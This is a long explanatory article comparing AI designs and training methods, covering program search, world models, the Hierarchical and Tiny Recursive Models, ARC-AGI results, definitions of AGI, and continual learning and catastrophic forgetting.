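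DreamCoder's clearest result came from 108 text-editing problems in a programming competition. With ten minutes for each problem, it solved 3.7 per cent before learning and 79.6 per cent afterwards. With the competition's larger computing allowance, it solved 84.3 per cent, slightly more than the best specialised entry. In another test, it received numerical examples of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from school and college courses and found formulas for 93 per cent of them. It first worked out pieces of vector algebra, then used them to express laws such as Newton's second law.

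The people running that test had already chosen the quantities to measure and given DreamCoder suitable basic operations, whereas Newton had to decide that mass and acceleration were worth considering. DreamCoder's search also took roughly a year of processor time for 20 simple tasks when it had to rediscover standard programming tools from a very small starting language. LLMs can now guide such a search much better, because a model trained on code can propose a complete program in seconds. In 2025, Ellis's group used an LLM to write many small programs, each describing one regularity in an Atari game, and then learned how much weight to give each one.

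François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, and Mike Knoop founded Ndea in January 2025 to develop program search on a larger scale. Chollet distinguishes abstraction by similarity, as when someone recognises a face, from abstraction by exact structure, as when someone notices that two procedures have the same steps. Neural networks do the first kind well. He wants a system that uses the first kind to guide a search for the second, writes a new program for each unfamiliar task, and stores useful pieces in a library for all later tasks. Such a system would resemble DreamCoder's cycle, but with a much better guide for the search. Ndea has disclosed little about its progress, so the evidence for its approach still comes mostly from other people's systems.

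### Weighing rival theories

A program search that stops at the first program to fit the data can be badly wrong if another program fits equally well. In February 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed a different approach called Scientist AI. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use all the plausible theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. Bengio's main motive is safety. He wants a system that answers questions without having goals of its own.

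Suppose that a factory machine keeps shutting down. The theories are that it overheats (H) or that its power supply is faulty (F), and experience with similar machines gives them probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent. Then the machine shuts down on a freezing morning. That would happen with probability 5 per cent if H were true and 40 per cent if F were true. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by how well the theory predicted the evidence:

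H: 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04

F: 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.08

Dividing by the total of 0.12 gives 33 per cent for H and 67 per cent for F. Now someone asks whether a bigger fan would stop the shutdowns. If that would work with probability 90 per cent under H and 3 per cent under F, the answer is:

0.33 × 0.90 + 0.67 × 0.03 ≈ 32 per cent

A system that accepted its best theory as true would answer 3 per cent, and one that had never considered the power supply would answer 90 per cent.

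This calculation takes a minute with two theories, but 100 bits can encode about 10³⁰ theories, and no computer can score them all. Bengio's group has therefore developed networks that learn to produce theories in proportion to their scores, so a theory twice as probable as another should appear twice as often. These networks are themselves statistical learners, and their mistakes affect the probabilities. If the real cause is a loose cable and the network never proposes it, the calculation above still divides 100 per cent between two wrong theories.

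Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025, with about $30 million from donors, to build Scientist AI. The original proposal was an argument and a research plan, and LawZero has not yet demonstrated a complete system that could compete with an LLM. Scientist AI therefore has no measured result to compare with V-JEPA 2's or DreamCoder's.

### Learning the rules of a game

Smaller systems have shown that weighing theories can work. In 2021, Pedro Tsividis and colleagues, including Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman, built one called the Explore, Model, Plan Agent (EMPA). It addresses the challenge posed by Frostbite, the igloo game that the DQN learned so slowly.

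EMPA's theory of a game lists the kinds of object, how each kind moves, what happens when two kinds touch, and how a player wins or loses. When the effect of touching a yellow square is uncertain, EMPA plans how to touch one. The result rules out some theories, and EMPA uses those that remain to simulate its next moves. On 90 simple Atari-style games, it learned about as quickly as people did, within minutes of play, while a standard deep-learning agent needed far more experience.

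EMPA had a large advantage. It received a list of objects and positions instead of pixels, and the researchers had written the games in the same language that EMPA used to express its theories. The correct theory was therefore always among the theories it could search, which isn't guaranteed in real situations.

AXIOM, which the company VERSES published in 2025, removes part of this advantage by starting from pixels. It assigns each pixel to an object and sorts the objects into types. It then uses a set of simple rules to describe how each object moves. A ball crossing the screen might follow "move 3 pixels right" until it reaches a wall, and then "move 3 pixels left". A separate component learns when each rule applies. AXIOM adds a rule when the existing ones fit badly, and later merges redundant rules. It updates its estimates by Bayesian inference after every frame and doesn't use backpropagation.

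VERSES tested AXIOM on ten games, with only 10,000 steps of play in each. It compared AXIOM with DreamerV3, which learns a neural world model and practises inside it, and BBF, an efficient descendant of the DQN. AXIOM did as well as or better than both in every game. It had between 0.3 and 1.6 million adjustable numbers, compared with about 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3.

This is good evidence that a built-in idea of objects reduces the experience a system needs when its world contains a few objects that move in simple ways. But VERSES designed both the games and the system that played them, and 10,000 steps is very few for methods that usually learn from many more. A photograph of a kitchen would be a harder test than coloured shapes on a plain background.

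### Breadth, money and scale

The results so far are strong on small areas and missing almost everywhere else.

| System | What it has done | What its designers supplied |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | Simple tasks for a robot arm on a table, recognising and anticipating actions in video | The training objective, goal pictures |
| DreamCoder | Eight kinds of small programming problem | A starting language and chosen tasks |
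| EMPA | 90 simple games | A language for theories, a list of objects |
| AXIOM | Ten simple games | The idea that scenes consist of objects with simple motions |
| Large language models | Examinations, programming, translation, web research, mathematics, unfamiliar puzzle games | The transformer, trillions of tokens of text, rewards |

No system in the upper rows can do most of what the last row lists. V-JEPA 2 could answer questions about videos only after Meta's researchers connected it to an LLM. An LLM alone could not have moved the cup, but LLMs are far ahead in the breadth that AGI requires.

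Proponents reply that the comparison is unfair because the money and computers have gone to LLMs. Kimi K3 does have almost 190,000 times as many weights as LeWorldModel, and LawZero's starting budget was about 3 per cent of what AMI raised. A design that has never had a large training run could have an advantage that is hard to see at small scale, as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM would have been.

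This is a reasonable argument for funding more tests, but it is weak evidence that the designs would win them. Investors put money into LLMs partly because each larger model worked better than the last. V-JEPA 2 has the beginnings of a similar record. Its average score on six recognition tests rose from 84.2 to 88.2 per cent, cutting errors by about a quarter, after its developers used eleven times as many videos, a model three times as large, longer training, and sharper, longer clips. A comparable record for DreamCoder, EMPA or AXIOM over a wide range of sizes would make the proponents' case much stronger.

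An explanatory design could be better in principle and still not be the first to become an AGI. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* raises the possibility that LLMs will reach AGI before any of the alternatives is ready.

### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known general objection to these designs comes from Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. His 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of more computation had beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Researchers wrote chess programs around what masters know, but the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search. Something similar happened in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Built-in knowledge helped at first, which is why researchers kept trying it, but it later limited progress.

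If the pattern holds, AXIOM's objects and EMPA's language for theories are what Sutton warned against. They speed up early learning on small games, but may hinder a system that has to deal with smoke, traffic jams or inflation, which don't behave like coloured shapes.

The objection is weaker against the other systems, because Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computation. DreamCoder uses both and builds most of its library itself. JEPA learns its descriptions from data. As the roboticist Rodney Brooks pointed out in a 2019 reply to Sutton, the successful neural networks also contain human ideas. LeCun's convolutional networks, which came to dominate computer vision, are built on the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in a picture. Some built-in assumptions evidently remain useful as systems get larger, but nobody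 has a reliable way to tell in advance which ones will.

Sutton himself doesn't think his lesson favours LLMs. In an interview in September 2025, he said that they learn from text people have written, which is a way of building in human knowledge, and not from the consequences of their own actions. He expects systems that learn continually from experience to overtake them. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards addresses part of his criticism, but that learning stops when the developer releases the model.

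## When new designs were tested against standard ones, what made the difference?

Sutton drew his lesson from decades of research in which designs, data and computers all changed together. With small networks, researchers can change the design and the training separately to see which produces a gain. They have done this most thoroughly with a puzzle-solving network from the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence, whose strong first results seemed to come from its design.

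### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The puzzles came from ARC-AGI-1, a test that François Chollet published in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. For example, every enclosed area might turn yellow. The solver has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Each task has its own rule, so remembering old answers helps little.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* that a network with only 27 million weights and no earlier training on text scored 40.3 per cent, compared with 34.5 per cent for OpenAI's much larger o3-mini. They credited the network's brain-inspired design, which has two connected modules. The low-level module revises its vectors several times while the high-level module's vectors stay fixed. The high-level module then updates once, giving the low-level module a new starting point.

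After a few of these cycles, the network produces an answer. It can then start another round from its current vectors and try to improve the answer, up to 16 times. During training, the program checks the answer after every round and changes the weights before the next one begins.

The ARC Prize Foundation tested the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) on hidden tasks. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports a score of 32 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, which the foundation considers impressive for such a small model. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder version from 2025, HRM scored 2 per cent, which the foundation doesn't count as meaningful progress.

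To find the source of the score, ARC Prize then replaced HRM's two modules with a transformer of the same size and changed nothing else. The transformer came within about 5 percentage points of HRM without any tuning. HRM used more computation, which may explain part of that gap.

The repeated rounds mattered far more. A second round added 13 points, and eight rounds doubled the score. Most of this benefit came from training. A network trained with up to 16 rounds but limited to one in the test still scored over 15 points higher than a network trained with only one. Training to improve rough answers apparently made the first answer better too.

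The transformer in this comparison still ran inside HRM's loop, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary transformer, which passes through its layers once, would have done as well. A one-pass network of the same size scored only 21.0 per cent on ARC-AGI-1. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found that one-pass models fell well behind on difficult Sudoku puzzles too, while a transformer that repeated its layers without any hierarchy slightly outperformed HRM. Repeating layers is a design choice, so design did matter here, but the brain-inspired hierarchy contributed little.

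HRM's training data also weaken its score as evidence of general ability. The network trained on the example pairs from the tasks it was later tested on, though not on the test answers. When ARC Prize removed all other tasks from training, the score on the public tasks fell only from 41 to 31 per cent. At test time the network receives a grid and a code that identifies the task, but no examples, so it can't be used on a task that was missing from its training.

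### A smaller network with higher scores

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung in Montreal, simplified HRM into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), in which a single two-layer network does the work of both HRM modules. The network keeps a current answer and separate working notes, both as vectors. It revises the notes six times, then the answer once, and repeats the cycle.

| | HRM | TRM |
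|---|---|---|
| Weights | 27 million | 5–7 million |
| Difficult Sudoku | 55.0% | 87.4% |
| Difficult mazes | 74.5% | 85.3% |
| ARC-AGI-1, public tasks | 40.3% | 44.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2, public tasks | 5.0% | 7.8% |

In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) also measured how much each change contributed on Sudoku, training the network on 1,000 puzzles and their shuffled copies. The largest gain came from a change in the training method. HRM's method traces an error back through only the last step of each module. Tracing it back through a whole cycle raised TRM's score from 56.5 to 87.4 per cent.

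Two changes to the design had smaller effects. Using separate networks for the notes and the answer lowered the score to 82.4 per cent, and using four layers instead of two lowered it to 79.5. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that the bigger networks memorised the small training set. Replacing attention with a simpler way of mixing information between squares had a larger effect, which depended on the puzzle. It raised the Sudoku score from 74.7 to 87.4 per cent, but the model then solved none of the mazes.

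### Does the hierarchy help after all?

TRM dropped the second network but kept two sets of vectors, one changing quickly and the other slowly. When Jolicoeur-Martineau merged them, the Sudoku score fell to 71.9 per cent. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, found a way to merge them without this loss. In their network, each number s in a single set of vectors changes at its own rate a:

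s_new = (1 − a)·s_old + a·o

Here o is the network's latest output. If a is 1, the number becomes that output. If a is 1/49, an old value still has 54 per cent of its weight after 30 updates, because (48/49)³⁰ ≈ 0.54. The network uses all the numbers, but the program reads the answer only from the slower half.

This version solved 91.2 per cent of the Sudoku puzzles. The score fell to 81.9 per cent when every number changed at the same moderate rate, and to 55.0 per cent when every number copied the latest output. Having fast and slow parts therefore helps, although they needn't be separate modules. The new network also scored 50.0 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

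Glass and colleagues also found a mistake in TRM's maze data. Some mazes have several shortest paths, and the program that rotated and reflected the training mazes didn't always mark the path that the test expected. With corrected data and slightly different training settings, TRM scored 94.5 per cent on the mazes instead of the published 85.3, and the new design did no better.

The results for language are less consistent. Han (2026), in *Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers*, trained models with about 1.2 billion weights to predict text. One model, which repeated a single block of layers, never got its error below about 7.6, equivalent to a typical probability of 0.05 per cent for the correct token. A second, with fast and slow modules, reached 4.18, or 1.5 per cent. But with the same settings, the second model did slightly worse than an ordinary transformer with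 four layers.

Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, ran a larger and better controlled test, with models of 730 million weights trained on 336 billion tokens. Adding fast and slow states changed six of ten test scores by more than a point, raising three and lowering three. The score on a set of difficult mathematics problems fell from 29.2 to 22.0 per cent. Their models without the hierarchy learned normally, so the lack of a hierarchy may not be why Han's single-block model failed. However, Huang and colleagues used the same weights for the fast and slow updates, and separate modules might do better. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, a comparison across six kinds of problem, likewise reports that the benefit of an explicit hierarchy depends on the problem.

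HRM's developers have since built a language model with separate modules. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HRM-Text*, changed the design and the training in steps, using equal amounts of computation. These are the scores on MMLU, the broad multiple-choice exam:

| | Transformer | HRM |
|---|---|---|
| Predict every token of the question and answer | 40.6% | 43.7% |
| Predict only the answer | 47.7% | 50.6% |
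| Also let the tokens of the question attend to later ones in the question | 53.2% | 60.7% |

Predicting only the answer, a change in training, added about 7 points to either design. HRM added about 3 points in the first two rows and 7.6 in the last. The change to attention is, strictly speaking, a design change because it affects which tokens the network can use, but it needs no new parts and works in an ordinary transformer.

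On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, however, using HRM added 17.8 points before any other change, almost as much as the 21.4 points the transformer gained from predicting only the answer. These are the developer's own results, and all the models were trained on questions and answers, which resemble the tests.

### Recombining known commands

Another set of experiments tested an old criticism of neural networks, that they can't reliably combine familiar parts in new ways. In 2018 Brenden Lake and the linguist Marco Baroni created SCAN, a collection of about 20,000 simple commands that a network must translate into actions. For instance, "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK.

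Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks on a random 80 per cent of the commands, and the networks got 99.8 per cent of the others right. In a harder test, the training data included "jump" only as a command on its own, while the other verbs appeared in many combinations. A person who knows "jump" and "walk twice" immediately understands "jump twice", but the best network got only 1.2 per cent of the new "jump" commands right. On commands that needed longer sequences of actions than any in training, the best score was 20.8 per cent.

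Several groups responded with special designs. In 2020 Jonathan Gordon and colleagues built a network that treats verbs as interchangeable. It got 99 per cent of the "jump" commands right but only about 16 per cent of the longer ones. Xinyun Chen and colleagues connected a network to a symbolic machine that could store and combine partial results. The combined system scored 100 per cent on both.

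In 2023 Lake and Baroni got human-like results from a standard transformer with about 1.4 million weights. They changed the training tasks, using a method they called meta-learning for compositionality. In each task, the network received a few example commands with their translations and then had to translate a new command. Word meanings changed between tasks, so "jump" might mean WALK in one and LOOK in another. Memorising a word's meaning therefore didn't help, and the network had to work it out from the examples and combine it with the rest of the command.

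After this training, the network made errors on fewer than 1 per cent of the "jump" commands. The same transformer with ordinary training made at least seven times as many errors across the tests, so the improvement came from the training rather than from replacing the recurrent networks of 2018 with a transformer. Lake and Baroni also gave 25 people a similar task with invented words. The people gave the logically correct answer 80.7 per cent of the time, and the network 82.4 per cent. The network also made some of the same mistakes as the people, because Lake and Baroni had included such mistakes in its training.

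But the network got all of SCAN's longer commands wrong. It also failed completely on three kinds of new sentence structure in COGS, a test of converting English sentences into logical form. Practice with changing word meanings had taught it little beyond how to handle new word meanings.

This is good evidence for the training view, since many researchers had taken the "jump" failure as a sign that networks needed special parts. The training also depended heavily on its designers, who knew which ability was missing and wrote tasks that required it, much as Gordon and colleagues knew which symmetry to build in. The symbolic machine still did better on longer commands, although its developers had designed it for problems like SCAN.

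### ARC-AGI-2 from 3 to 95 per cent

ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-2 to challenge reasoning models and keeps some of its tasks hidden so that developers can't train on them. Scores still rose very quickly.

| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro in a harness from the company Poetiq | 54% |
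| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% |

The last score comes from OpenAI's own table of results. None of these systems is known to have a design made for ARC puzzles.

Search made a large difference in December 2025, when Poetiq's harness had Gemini 3 Pro propose a solution, check it and revise it. This added 23 points without changing the model, but according to ARC Prize (2025), it raised the cost from $0.81 to about $31 a task. A few months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed that score without the harness.

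The newer models also search, but within their own reasoning. On one task, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000. ARC Prize expected developers to build the methods of outside harnesses into their models in this way. A single score for Astra can't separate the effect of better weights from that of longer search.

Familiarity with the puzzles probably helped too. ARC files store colours as numbers, and ARC Prize doesn't mention ARC or explain the numbers in its test. Yet Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched numbers to colours in its reasoning, writing "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". ARC Prize concludes that ARC data were well represented in the model's training, although it can't tell whether Google did this deliberately. Hidden tasks prevent a model from memorising the answers, but developers can still train it on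 hundreds of public tasks of the same kind.

Cost also separates these systems from people. The winner of ARC Prize's 2025 contest, which limits computing power, scored 24 per cent at $0.20 a task. ARC Prize thought at the time that high accuracy was mostly a matter of engineering, but that achieving it cheaply would take new ideas.

### Does this count as program synthesis?

Chollet expected that solving ARC would require program synthesis, or writing a new program for each task. Some entries do this explicitly. Eric Pang's system uses an LLM to write Python programs, tests them on the example grids, improves the best ones and saves useful pieces in a library. Jeremy Berman's does something similar with plain English instructions instead of Python.

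ARC Prize uses the term more broadly. It describes a chain of thought as a program in natural language, and says that HRM's training writes a program into the network's weights. It describes CompressARC in much the same way. CompressARC trains a separate network with only 76,000 weights on each puzzle and solves about 20 per cent of ARC-AGI-1.

If any procedure that turns one grid into another is a program, every system that solves ARC performs program synthesis, and the term is no use for deciding between the two views. A narrower definition would require a program that a person can read and run on a new grid. Pang's Python programs meet this definition, but a chain of thought meets it only partly, because the written steps may omit some of what the model did. HRM doesn't meet it, because its rule exists only in the weights. ARC Prize suspects that such hidden programs won't generalise.

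Even under the narrower definition, the program-writing systems that did well on ARC relied on an LLM to propose programs. Their results support searching over explicit programs, but not replacing the LLM.

### Photographs and medical scans

A test in computer vision used far more data. In 2020, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google tried dropping most of the structure built into convolutional networks. Their Vision Transformer cuts a picture into small squares and treats each one like a token.

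The Vision Transformer did worse than convolutional networks of similar size when trained on 1.3 million images, about as well with 14 million, and better with 300 million. Its best version scored 88.6 per cent on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, compared with 87.5 per cent for a leading convolutional network, and needed about a quarter as much computation to train.

Later work complicated this result. Researchers at Facebook soon trained a competitive Vision Transformer on the smaller set of 1.3 million images, mainly by altering the images in many ways during training. In 2023 a team at Google DeepMind found that convolutional networks performed about as well as Vision Transformers when trained with comparable data and computation. Large datasets had therefore made the built-in structure of convolutional networks unnecessary, but had not made it a serious handicap.

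Convolutional networks still had an advantage in medical imaging in 2024. Fabian Isensee and colleagues at the German Cancer Research Center compared networks that mark organs and tumours in three-dimensional scans, using six datasets of between 30 and about 1,250 scans each. Convolutional networks performed best when every design had a careful set-up and similar computing power. Several published papers had claimed that transformers or other newer designs were better, but many of those claims relied on comparisons with poorly tuned convolutional networks.

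### When built-in structure is worth having

The results for pictures suggest that built-in structure helps most when data are scarce. If one network needs 10,000 scans to learn a task and another needs only 1,000 because of its built-in structure, a hospital with 2,000 scans should use the second. A company with 300 million photographs could use either.

Most rules in the ARC puzzles still work if the colours are swapped. Models have been given this symmetry through data and through design, and both approaches required a person to know about it first. HRM learned it from up to 1,000 altered copies of each task, although ARC Prize found that 300 were nearly as good. Nine colours can be rearranged in 362,880 ways, so HRM was trained on only a tiny sample. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a network with the symmetry built in, so that swapping two colours in the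 input always swaps them in the output. This network has 2 million weights, compared with TRM's 7 million and HRM's 27 million.

The pattern has exceptions. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, so a better design can matter more as data increases. And more examples of the same kind might not have taught Lake and Baroni's network to produce longer sequences.

Huang and colleagues also found that design had a large effect when data was plentiful. After 336 billion tokens, a model that repeated only its middle layers scored 32.8 per cent on the difficult mathematics problems, while one that repeated all its layers scored 20.8 per cent. In a larger experiment, they used equal computation to compare a model that repeated its middle layers with an ordinary one that had four times as many weights. The two did equally well on those problems, and the smaller model did better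 on school mathematics. But the smaller model scored 51 per cent on a test of general knowledge, compared with 59 per cent for the ordinary one, probably because it had fewer weights in which to store facts.

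## Do the remaining weaknesses come from training or from design?

Researchers can replace one part of a small network and retrain it in a day, but nobody outside OpenAI can do that with GPT-6 Astra. For the largest systems, researchers have to infer the answer from what those systems still do badly and from the repairs that have worked on smaller models.

### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It assigns 10 points to each of ten abilities taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists derived from more than a century of tests on people.

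| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The zeros for memory storage are the most striking result, but they account for only 10 of the 43 points that GPT-5 lost, so with perfect memory storage it would still have scored 67. It lost another 7 points for speed, partly because it was slow with images and sound.

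The total depends on weighting the abilities equally. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system with 90 per cent for speed and nothing for memory storage would still get 9 points for speed, though it could retain nothing from one session to the next. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses averages that penalise weak abilities more heavily, which lowers GPT-5's score to about 24 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system could score 90 per cent overall and still have a kind of amnesia.

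No comparable total exists for the models of 2026. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra's results with many proposed tests of general intelligence and found that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the relevant abilities. Learning is one of them. Google DeepMind has its own list of ten abilities (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), and Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* includes learning among the five that most lack good tests.

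### Ordinary engineering or a breakthrough?

Adam Khoja, one of the paper's authors, also co-wrote *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), which sorts the gaps by whether closing them would take ordinary engineering, a "standard breakthrough" like the first reasoning models, or a paradigm shift like the pretrained transformer. Khoja and Hiscott think ordinary engineering can probably close every gap except continual learning, which needs a standard breakthrough but probably not a paradigm shift.

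Their evidence is mostly the speed of recent progress. On part of a spatial reasoning test called SPACE, GPT-4o scored 43.8 per cent in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8 per cent in 2025, while people average 88.9 per cent. OpenAI had closed about 60 per cent of the gap with people in 15 months. On MindCube, a test of remembering where things are in a space, GPT-4o scored 38.8 per cent and GPT-5 scored 59.7 per cent.

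Their examples also favour the training view. The first reasoning models came mainly from a new way of training, whereas the transformer was a new design. But a trend in scores can't show that the next advance will be of the same kind, and both models scored zero on continual learning, so there was no trend to extend for that ability.

### Why learning something new erases something old

Hendrycks and colleagues test memory storage in a new session, with external tools switched off. In one test, the AI hears several named speakers and has to identify them by voice after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. In another, someone teaches it an invented cipher and later asks for a message in that cipher.

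The obvious solution, to keep training the model on whatever it encounters, often damages its old abilities. This effect is called catastrophic forgetting. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, after teaching a network to add one to a number and then to add two. As the network learned the second set of sums, it quickly lost the first.

A model with two weights is enough to show why. Suppose that it estimates a parcel's delivery time in days:

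time = w₁ + w₂·x

Here x is 1 for an express parcel and 0 for an ordinary one. The model was first trained only on express parcels, which take 2 days, and reached w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1. Now it trains only on ordinary parcels, which take 3 days. Because x is 0 for all of them, w₂ has no effect on the error and doesn't change. Training raises w₁ to 3, so the model now predicts that express parcels will take 4 days.

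The model can represent both facts, since w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1 would get both right. Training on a mixture of old and new parcels would find those values, but nothing in the new parcels alone steers training towards them.

In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind proposed penalising changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. This helped a network learn several Atari games one after another. In the parcel example, though, giving the penalty and the new data equal importance would leave w₁ at 2 and w₂ at 1, and both estimates would be wrong by a day.

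Mixing in old data works better, but for a large model it means keeping a representative sample of everything it has learned and retraining on it with each update. The training method also matters. Idan Shenfeld and colleagues at MIT reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning damaged old abilities less than imitation of worked examples did, even when both taught the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning strengthens answers that the model already gives occasionally, so its behaviour needs to change less.

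### Where should new knowledge go?

Developers have tried storing new knowledge outside the network, in its ordinary weights, and in special layers that keep changing while the model runs.

| Remedy | What changes | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Saved notes and longer context | Mostly the harness | Notes leave things out, and long contexts are expensive |
| Retraining on new experience | Training | Forgetting, and the amount of data needed |
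| Memory layers that learn while running | Design | Little evidence beyond small models and single long texts |

Commercial systems in late 2026 depend mainly on the first. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude save facts about a user and insert them into later conversations, and coding agents write notes to files. This works well for a telephone number or a preference for short emails, but less well for the voice test, because a note like "Anna: low voice, speaks slowly" could describe many people. A longer context keeps more detail, but an agent that reads and writes 100,000 tokens an hour fills even a million-token context in ten hours.

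Hendrycks and colleagues call the use of long contexts in place of memory a "capability contortion", and their ban on tools appears to rule out saved files too. If saved files count as memory, a better harness might be enough for AGI. Otherwise, developers have to change the training or the design.

Some companies already update their models' weights regularly. In 2025 Cursor said it was retraining the model behind its code suggestions on users' reactions and releasing new versions several times a day. But all users share that model, so it doesn't learn one programmer's project the way a colleague would.

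Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a long-term memory could be a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that training adjusts while the main network stays fixed. An experiment by Jessy Lin and colleagues, published the same month, makes this look less promising. They taught a small language model new facts, then tested it on questions it could answer before the training. Its score on those questions fell by 89 per cent when training could change every weight and by 71 per cent with a LoRA adapter. It fell by only 11 per cent when they gave the model a memory layer of many separate slots and trained only the slots most specific to the new facts. The model learned the new facts equally well with all three methods.

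This is good evidence that design can reduce forgetting, although the rule for choosing slots was part of the training method. The evidence also concerns only isolated facts, whereas learning to run a particular laboratory well would probably require changes in many places at once.

### A layer that trains itself

The third remedy makes it hard to say where training ends and design begins. A recurrent layer like those in Olmo Hybrid keeps a table of numbers, S. Suppose that the table should return a value v when the layer looks it up with a vector k of length 1. The lookup gives S·k, so the error is:

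½‖S·k − v‖²

A training program would reduce this error by moving S a small step against the gradient, which is (S·k − v)·kᵀ. With a step size of β:

S_new = S − β·(S·k − v)·kᵀ = S·(I − β·k·kᵀ) + β·v·kᵀ

Olmo Hybrid's recurrent layers update their tables by this rule, except for the scaling and a factor that makes old entries fade. Each layer therefore performs one training step for every token it reads. Kimi K3's recurrent layers use a variant of the same rule, so a commercial model already in use learns in this limited sense. The rule is part of the design because the designers fixed it in advance, but it functions as an optimiser.

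Such a table can also forget. If S = (5, 0), looking up the vector (1, 0) returns 5. Suppose the layer then stores 10 under (0.8, 0.6), with β = 1. Looking up (0.8, 0.6) first returns 4, so the error is 6, and the update changes the table to (9.8, 3.6). The new vector now returns 10, but the old one returns 9.8 instead of 5 because the two vectors overlap.

Titans, which Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google introduced at the end of 2024, replaces the table with a small neural network that can hold more. It updates the network's weights during use, changing them more when the input is surprising, and lets old content fade. Titans handled texts of more than 2 million tokens. In 2025 Behrouz and colleagues extended the idea in *Nested Learning*, which treats a network's design and its optimiser as the same kind of process running at different speeds. Their system, Hope, updates some blocks often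 and others rarely, so a passing detail need not disturb what the slower blocks have learned. At sizes up to 1.3 billion weights, Hope did slightly better than Titans and ordinary transformers on language tests.

Arnuv Tandon and colleagues reached a similar result with a different approach in late 2025. They took a fairly standard transformer that attends only to nearby tokens and kept training it by next-token prediction on the text it was reading. An earlier stage of training had prepared its weights for this. The 3-billion-weight model's predictions improved with longer texts as much as those of a transformer with full attention, and it ran 2.7 times as fast on texts of 128,000 tokens. It was much worse than the full-attention transformer at finding one exact detail in a long text.

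Behrouz and colleagues call their approach a new architecture, while Tandon and colleagues describe theirs as continual learning in a standard architecture. If either approach became the basis of the first AGI, each side of the debate could claim it was right. But neither group showed a model accumulating skills over months of work.

### Tworek, Karpathy and Sutton on continual learning

Jerry Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, once thought that large-scale reinforcement learning was the last piece needed for AGI, and in 2024 he expected AGI in 2025. By 2026 he had concluded that reinforcement learning had not led to AGI, according to 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), a Chinese article based on an interview with him and his co-founder Rohan Anil.

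Tworek still thinks reinforcement learning works. He complains that researchers design training tasks around the abilities they want and then test on similar tasks, so scores rise while users keep bringing problems that nobody prepared for. After each new kind of failure, people have to collect examples and retrain the model. In The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*, he says models don't have a very good mechanism for updating their knowledge after a failure.

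Tworek blames both the learning method and the network's structure. Someone learning to kick a ball tries repeatedly and adjusts, much as in reinforcement learning, but someone learning mathematics may read a definition and think about it without receiving any reward. He therefore expects to need several learning mechanisms, and wants to build the ability to learn into the architecture. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation* reports that his company is working on new learning algorithms and architectures. He and Anil don't think they must abandon the transformer entirely.

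Andrej Karpathy, who said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, attributes the weaknesses more to the learning method. He objects that reinforcement learning rewards every step of a successful attempt, including the mistakes. He also says that models have nothing like sleep, during which people may turn the day's experience into lasting knowledge. But he expects that systems ten years from now will still be very large neural networks trained by gradient descent, with some changes to their structure.

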